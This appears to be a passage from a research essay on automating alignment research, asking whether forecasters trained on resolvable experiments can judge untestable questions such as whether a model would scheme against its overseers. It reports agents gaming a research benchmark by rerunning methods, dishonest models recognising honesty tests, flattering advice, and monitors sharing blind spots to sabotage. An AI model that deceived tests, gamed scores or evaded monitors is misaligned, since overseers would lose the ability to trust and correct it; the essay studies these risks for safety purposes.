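Neither alignment nor capabilities research has a clear advantage on questions that take months to resolve, because both often have to wait for the same new model. Researchers can sometimes get an early answer by testing a method on a larger model that already exists.

For questions that take years to resolve, capabilities research has a much larger supply because alignment is a young field. In 2026, one in twelve papers at the three conferences was about safety. But to ask whether a line of research had proved useful after five years, a developer would need papers from 2021 or earlier. From 2019 to 2021, the conferences accepted 66 safety papers and 10,978 others, about 166 for each safety paper.

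Success is also harder to define in alignment than in capabilities research. An optimiser that developers still use after five years probably trains models well, but a safety method that lasts as long may make models more pleasant to talk to without making them safer.

### Questions that are unsafe to settle

Some alignment questions have an answer that nobody can safely observe. Griffin (2026) calls these questions "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Griffin describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but it may kill the patient. Testing the drug in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not predict what will happen in a person.

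Griffin argues that capabilities researchers can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. It may be hard to tell whether a research idea is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark results. More direct tests, such as letting a model do real work, bring financial and legal risks, but a company can usually survive a failure and learn from it. Griffin means only that getting this feedback is fairly safe, not that building more capable AI is.

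Alignment researchers cannot release a superintelligence to find out whether it is misaligned and correct it afterwards, because releasing a misaligned one would be catastrophic. They also cannot safely train a model to produce alignment research that looks good to human reviewers, because the model would learn to impress them.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers need to know whether a model will take harmful actions once people use it in situations where it could do serious damage. Researchers can't observe this beforehand, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests, signals inside the model and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how much those results reveal about how the model will act in those situations, and no experiment settles whether that judgment is right.

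Waiting does not always resolve the question either, because good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would betray its overseers, and that tests and monitoring would expose 30% of such models. The chance that this model would betray them and be exposed is 3%. If nothing turns up, the chance that it would betray them falls only from 10% to 0.07/0.97, or about 7%. A developer who labelled every uneventful case "no" would train the forecaster to answer 3% when the true probability is 10%.

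Combining evidence is another problem. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but depend on the same unproven assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024 and the chance to 0.1%. If they amount to a single piece of evidence repeated ten times, the odds fall only to 1 to 2 and the chance to 33%. Even if every paper replicated perfectly, that might not show which figure is closer to the truth.

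### How much of alignment can be measured

Many alignment researchers work on questions that experiments can settle. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, researchers try to improve a measurable score. In "normal science", they interpret experiments and test explanations against new data, or check arguments with mathematics. In "conceptual research", they judge arguments mainly by thinking about them, because no test is available when they need the answer.

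Alignment includes all of these. Developers can try to lower a model's measured rate of sycophancy, and scientists can study why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave more widely. Conceptual work includes identifying new threats and deciding whether the overall case for a model's safety is sound.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. Researchers can run experiments on AI models quickly, look inside them, and often use much less compute than capabilities research needs. The table of datasets supports the point about compute, though Carlsmith warns that this could change if researchers had to compare different ways of training models from scratch. He also notes that some conceptual questions later become testable. For example, researchers once discussed deceptive models mostly in theory but can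 now experiment on them.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study is the best test so far of how much alignment researchers can do with measurable goals. It covers ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method.
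2. A monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small model with the method for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks, and checked for large losses of general ability.

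The overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. This encouraged the agents to find methods that worked on every benchmark.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases to open-ended conversations in which another AI tried to draw out the failure. On the seven failures for which human researchers had also proposed methods, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The best of about 150 noisy scores will also be partly due to luck.

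The scores would need some cleaning before a developer could use them as labels. A monitor that later reviewed the agents' work found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score. The check on general ability could miss drops of up to 11–13 percentage points. The winning methods for all ten failures lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by about 10 to 12 points.

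Many of the methods were also similar. For sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A forecaster trained on these results would mostly see versions of one approach.

### Many questions, but few about the worst failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found that improvements from optimising for a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests. A question about one benchmark can therefore have a clear, correct answer that reveals little about whether a model is safer. Capabilities benchmarks can mislead too, but users are likely to notice if a model with a high coding score writes bad code.

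Quick tests favour common failures. The study included a benchmark only if the original model scored below 90%, because otherwise the agents would have had little room to improve the model. This makes sense for comparing methods, but it excludes failures that a model shows only rarely.

Questions about rare failures take far more testing to resolve than questions about common outcomes. If a model sabotages one in every 10,000 day-long tasks, a developer would have to run about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A capabilities researcher could measure a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points by running 100 tasks of the same length. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts days, and worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

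Alignment is therefore mainly short of resolvable questions that are relevant. More fine-tuning experiments could supply thousands of additional labels about sycophancy or jailbreaks at low cost, but they would not resolve whether a model would betray its overseers. Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave, may come closest to providing relevant questions. Researchers can ask whether a monitoring method will catch a model trained to sabotage its work, and get an answer within days because they know which models they trained to misbehave. But the answer applies to a model whose flaw researchers put there, and a model that developed the same flaw on its own might hide it differently.

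## Would skill learned on questions that resolve carry over to alignment questions that do not?

If a model learned to forecast thousands of alignment experiments, developers would most want to ask it questions that no experiment can safely settle, such as whether a new model would act against its overseers. Nobody could score its answers to these questions, so they would have to rely on the skill carrying over from questions they could score.

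### Why the skill might carry over

A model can predict the results of a few experiments by remembering similar ones, but to predict thousands of varied experiments, it may have to learn why models behave as they do, such as how training data shape their habits. That understanding would be just as useful for questions that never resolve. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on this transfer, but they accept that a model trained to predict alignment results might learn to predict whether another model will scheme after release.

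In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Joshua Clymer proposes a related approach called "training for truth-seeking", in which people reward a model for improving its beliefs well, whatever it concludes. Graders would assess how it updates on evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, using questions on which they have few preconceptions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who keep the stone gliding in the right direction but cannot place it on the target. Developers would train several models this way and ask this "parliament" of advisers whether to deploy a new model.

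In Clymer's plan, the reward comes from human graders, and forecasts are only a check. Developers would hold out data from after 2020, then see whether the models made superhuman forecasts and discovered the main results of major research fields. Rewarding the forecasts directly would replace the graders' opinions with outcomes, but developers would still be relying on the models' habits to carry over from questions that resolve to questions that don't.

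Clymer argues that a model whose abilities did not extend to complex tasks would not yet be catastrophically dangerous, so developers can assume that dangerous models' abilities do extend to such tasks. This is a weak reason to expect much from training on forecasts. Dangerous models may well have broad abilities, but forecasting practice may not produce them, and a model could do great harm while being a poor judge of whether its successor is safe. Clymer makes a stronger point when he argues that a model's advice only has to be better than what people would conclude without it.

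Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the broadest version of the optimistic view in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He recalled that GPT-1, an early language model trained on a narrow set of literary texts, did not generalise well, but that GPT-2, trained on a wide range of web pages, could continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them, though nobody had taught it to. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise more widely too, as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and said there is already "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". His one remaining doubt about the long run concerned tasks that are hard to verify, such as making a fundamental scientific discovery.

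Bowkis and colleagues reply that success on tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, has a simpler explanation, which is that people can judge the results fairly reliably and developers can train on their feedback. Bowkis and colleagues think human judgment is often systematically wrong in alignment, and where it is, that feedback would teach the wrong thing. Rewarding predictions based on outcomes avoids this problem, but only for questions that resolve.

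### A proxy is no better than the tests behind it

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which developers want a model to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. For training on the proxy to work, good performance on it has to indicate good performance on the true task, and both the performance and that link have to hold in real use as well as in training.

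They worry less about the move to real use because developers can keep training on new data as it arrives. But new data would only supply more answers to the proxy questions. If doing well on those questions no longer meant doing well on the true task, further training would not reveal it.

The proxy is also, in their words, "no better than your alignment evaluations". Suppose honest models pass an honesty test 95% of the time, and so do dishonest models that recognise the test. A forecaster gets its best expected Brier score by predicting 95% for both. Learning to tell them apart would not improve that score, however many results it trains on, because a hidden trait affects the reward only if it changes a recorded outcome.

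Better questions could narrow this gap. For example, a developer could ask how much a model's failure rate will rise when researchers make a test look more like ordinary use. To answer many such questions well, a forecaster would have to learn which tests models recognize as tests. It would still learn nothing about a model that recognizes even the most realistic test.

Designing a test also takes more than predicting results. In Igoe and colleagues' biology study, the trained forecaster chose experiments no better than untrained models did until software turned its probabilities into choices. Even then it chose from a list, and the honesty test a developer needs may not be on any list. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that some alignment experiments probably don't measure what the researchers think they do, and that finding out which ones takes conceptual work. On this view, a model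 trained mainly on experimental results would become good at such work only by luck.

A model could also have the skill but not report its conclusions honestly. Clymer gives the example of a model that knows a great deal about the minimum wage but tells politicians what they already believe. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only on questions that will be scored. One commenter on his post argues that keeping a model from noticing which work people know how to evaluate would require severely restricting its knowledge, which might make it useless for research. Clymer accepts that his plan fails if the models start out badly misaligned or become so later. A developer would therefore have to establish that the forecaster was trustworthy before relying on its opinion of another model.

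Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to find out whether a proxy works. Researchers could understand generalisation well enough to predict it, or find ways to check the true task. For example, two AI systems might debate an answer until a person only had to judge one crucial point. If that worked, developers could reward performance on the true task directly and would need the proxy only to save effort.

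### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

A developer who treats linked studies as independent can badly underestimate the risk of scheming, as in the previous section's example of ten reassuring papers.

AI research may make such links more common, because the agents that write the papers can share weights and training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. This tendency is stronger among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. This is a problem for Clymer's parliament, because five advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.7 independent ones under the previous section's formula for linked questions.

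Training on outcomes should teach some of the necessary caution. A forecaster that counts five articles based on one press release as five confirmations will be overconfident, and the Brier score will penalise it. Models without such training often make this mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), language models judged false claims about invented people. Two smaller models accepted far more of the claims when they saw three reports instead of one. They ignored a note explaining that all the copies came from one source, although Gemini 2.5 Pro used it.

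Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* that a model can recognise that two papers share a source and still count them as independent evidence. They gave GPT-5.5 a medical claim and a report of a clinical trial supporting it, then showed it two more papers, one of which came from the same trial. For each of three claims, the model identified the paper from a separate trial in all ten attempts. But when it had to weigh the evidence, it counted the paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts. On two further claims, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. Five claims are very few, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume a model will use everything it knows.

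When told how strongly reports are correlated, the best models can weight them almost perfectly. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated the correlation between reports from the same source. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports, and at 0.6 they are worth 1.27. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly these weights. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them as 2.64 and 2.18 independent reports.

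A simple rule can't replace knowing how correlated the reports are. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count each source only once, Opus 5.5 and Sol gave worse answers in cases where the reports were independent.

Nobody can write into a prompt how ten safety papers are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues point out that results can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. If A and B are fair coin flips and C records whether they match, any two are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. A forecaster trained on past outcomes would have seen no example of those studies failing together.

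### How far skills have carried over so far

Published tests of transfer measure how well a skill carries over from one set of scored questions to another. Even between scored questions, the results are mixed. Training on world events improved calibration on unrelated benchmarks, but human and AI forecasters with good records on world events still underestimated AI progress. *FutureWorld* trained agents only on yes-or-no questions, and after eight days they had improved on other question formats and in most subject areas. Chandak and colleagues, however, found that training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

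The closest thing to a direct test of research judgment may be the work of Tong and colleagues. When they trained their larger judge model only on computer science papers, it also became better at predicting citations in other fields:

| Field | Gain from training on all fields | Gain from training on computer science only | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 10.1 points | 9.3 points | 92% |
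| Mathematics | 9.8 | 3.4 | 35% |
| Physics | 16.8 | 6.5 | 39% |
| Other fields | 13.5 | 7.2 | 53% |

Roughly a third to a half of the gain carried over to fields the judge had not trained on, though this may only reflect a sense of what becomes popular. The judge also predicted the same kind of outcome in every field. Moving from sycophancy scores to a model's hidden intentions would change the kind of outcome as well as the subject, and the experiment did not test that.

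*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) bears more directly on the hope that prediction teaches a model what drives behaviour. It trained a forecaster to predict how another language model would behave, including how consistent that model's answers would be across repeated runs. On a type of question left out of training, the forecaster did better than two leading models without this training. The researchers also fine-tuned it on entirely new datasets for up to about 600 further steps, which improved its forecasts on each one. Alignment questions that never resolve provide no data for this extra training.

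Records of past experiments carry over fairly well between similar setups. Wang and colleagues had a model choose 24 experiments in each of several rounds to improve a small language model. Including records from other environments in its initial prompt raised the best gain it found by 11.6%, compared with 15.8% for records from the same environment.

For alignment, the best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that results from weaker models helped predict which failures would emerge in stronger ones. But their most accurate forecaster uses the past rate of each failure, which doesn't exist for failures nobody has seen. The results of Chen, Wen and Kirchner also give some support to Amodei's emphasis on breadth, because improvements carried over to a new benchmark when the agents had aimed at several benchmarks at once, but not when they had aimed at one.

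Skill seems to carry over much less to questions that are far from the training questions in difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty and found that training on one level helped less the further away the tested level was. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is more encouraging. Nearly every training method in that study improved results on hard problems after training only on easy ones, and GRPO, the method most forecasting projects use, did best. In both studies, the hard problems had known answers and were longer or harder versions of the easy ones. Alignment questions that do not resolve, such as whether a model would betray its overseers, may differ in more than difficulty from questions that do, such as how a model will do on a sycophancy test.

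### Experiments that could test the transfer

Researchers could learn much more by testing models on questions whose answers they already have but keep hidden. Each experiment would need at least three copies of one model: one trained on resolvable alignment questions, one trained equally long on world events, and one with no extra training. If the first two improved equally, the gain would probably come from better general forecasting habits rather than from understanding how models behave.

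Chen and colleagues suggest leaving some types of misbehaviour out of training, then testing whether a forecaster can still flag them. A developer could also train a forecaster on multiple-choice results and score it on long conversations or on behaviour after release. Success in this second test would show that the skill can carry over from a weak measure to a better one, which Bowkis and colleagues question, but not that it carries over to behaviour that both measures miss.

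One experiment, based on an example from Bowkis and colleagues, would have the forecaster design honesty tests. Researchers would secretly train some models to be dishonest and leave others alone. The forecaster, trained only to predict the results of existing honesty tests, would then design new ones, and the researchers would count how many dishonest models each test caught and how many honest ones it wrongly flagged. If the forecaster's tests beat those of the copy without forecasting training, learning to predict would have helped it design tests. But, as with other model organisms, the result might not apply to a model that became dishonest on its own.

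Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, logs and code from a research project that ended after the agents' knowledge cutoff, and measuring how well they continue it. A forecaster trained on experiments that take hours could then be tested on decisions that took months to prove right or wrong. Under the earlier assumptions about noise, reliably detecting a Brier score improvement of 0.03 takes about 350 independent questions. If each project supplied ten questions with a correlation of 0.2, that would mean about 100 projects. There are enough recent safety papers, but researchers would probably have to persuade many teams to share unpublished notes. The records also show only the path each team took, so an agent that proposed a better one might look wrong.

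Researchers could **test a model with an early cutoff** on questions that experiments first answered years later. For example, they could ask a model that had read nothing after 2021 whether training on a narrow flaw can make a model misbehave broadly. They would have to take their questions from documents written before the cutoff, because questions written with hindsight would reveal which ideas turned out to matter. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to the real problem, since nobody could have scored the answers at the time. However, existing early-cutoff models are small, and there is little early alignment research. Apart from these limits, the main weakness is that the questions that later became testable may have been the easier ones.

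Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing models on sets of correlated events. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) offers a way to build these sets by having a language model find related questions and join them. One joint question is whether Donald Trump will win the 2024 election and US growth will also exceed 3.5% in 2025. The joint question needs its own score because a forecaster can get the probability of each event right but be wrong about how the events are linked.

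How strongly training penalises an underestimated risk depends on the scoring rule. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts and have the same blind spot, so they miss the same 10%. A forecaster that assumes they are independent will predict a 1% chance that both miss an attempt. Its expected Brier loss is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the correct forecast, so training would barely penalise a tenfold underestimate. Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss rises from 0.33 to 0.47, which gives a much clearer training signal.

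A model that did well on such questions would show that it can estimate links between events, including links nobody described to it, as long as similar links had appeared in past outcomes. It could still miss an assumption shared by every safety study if no outcome had ever contradicted that assumption.
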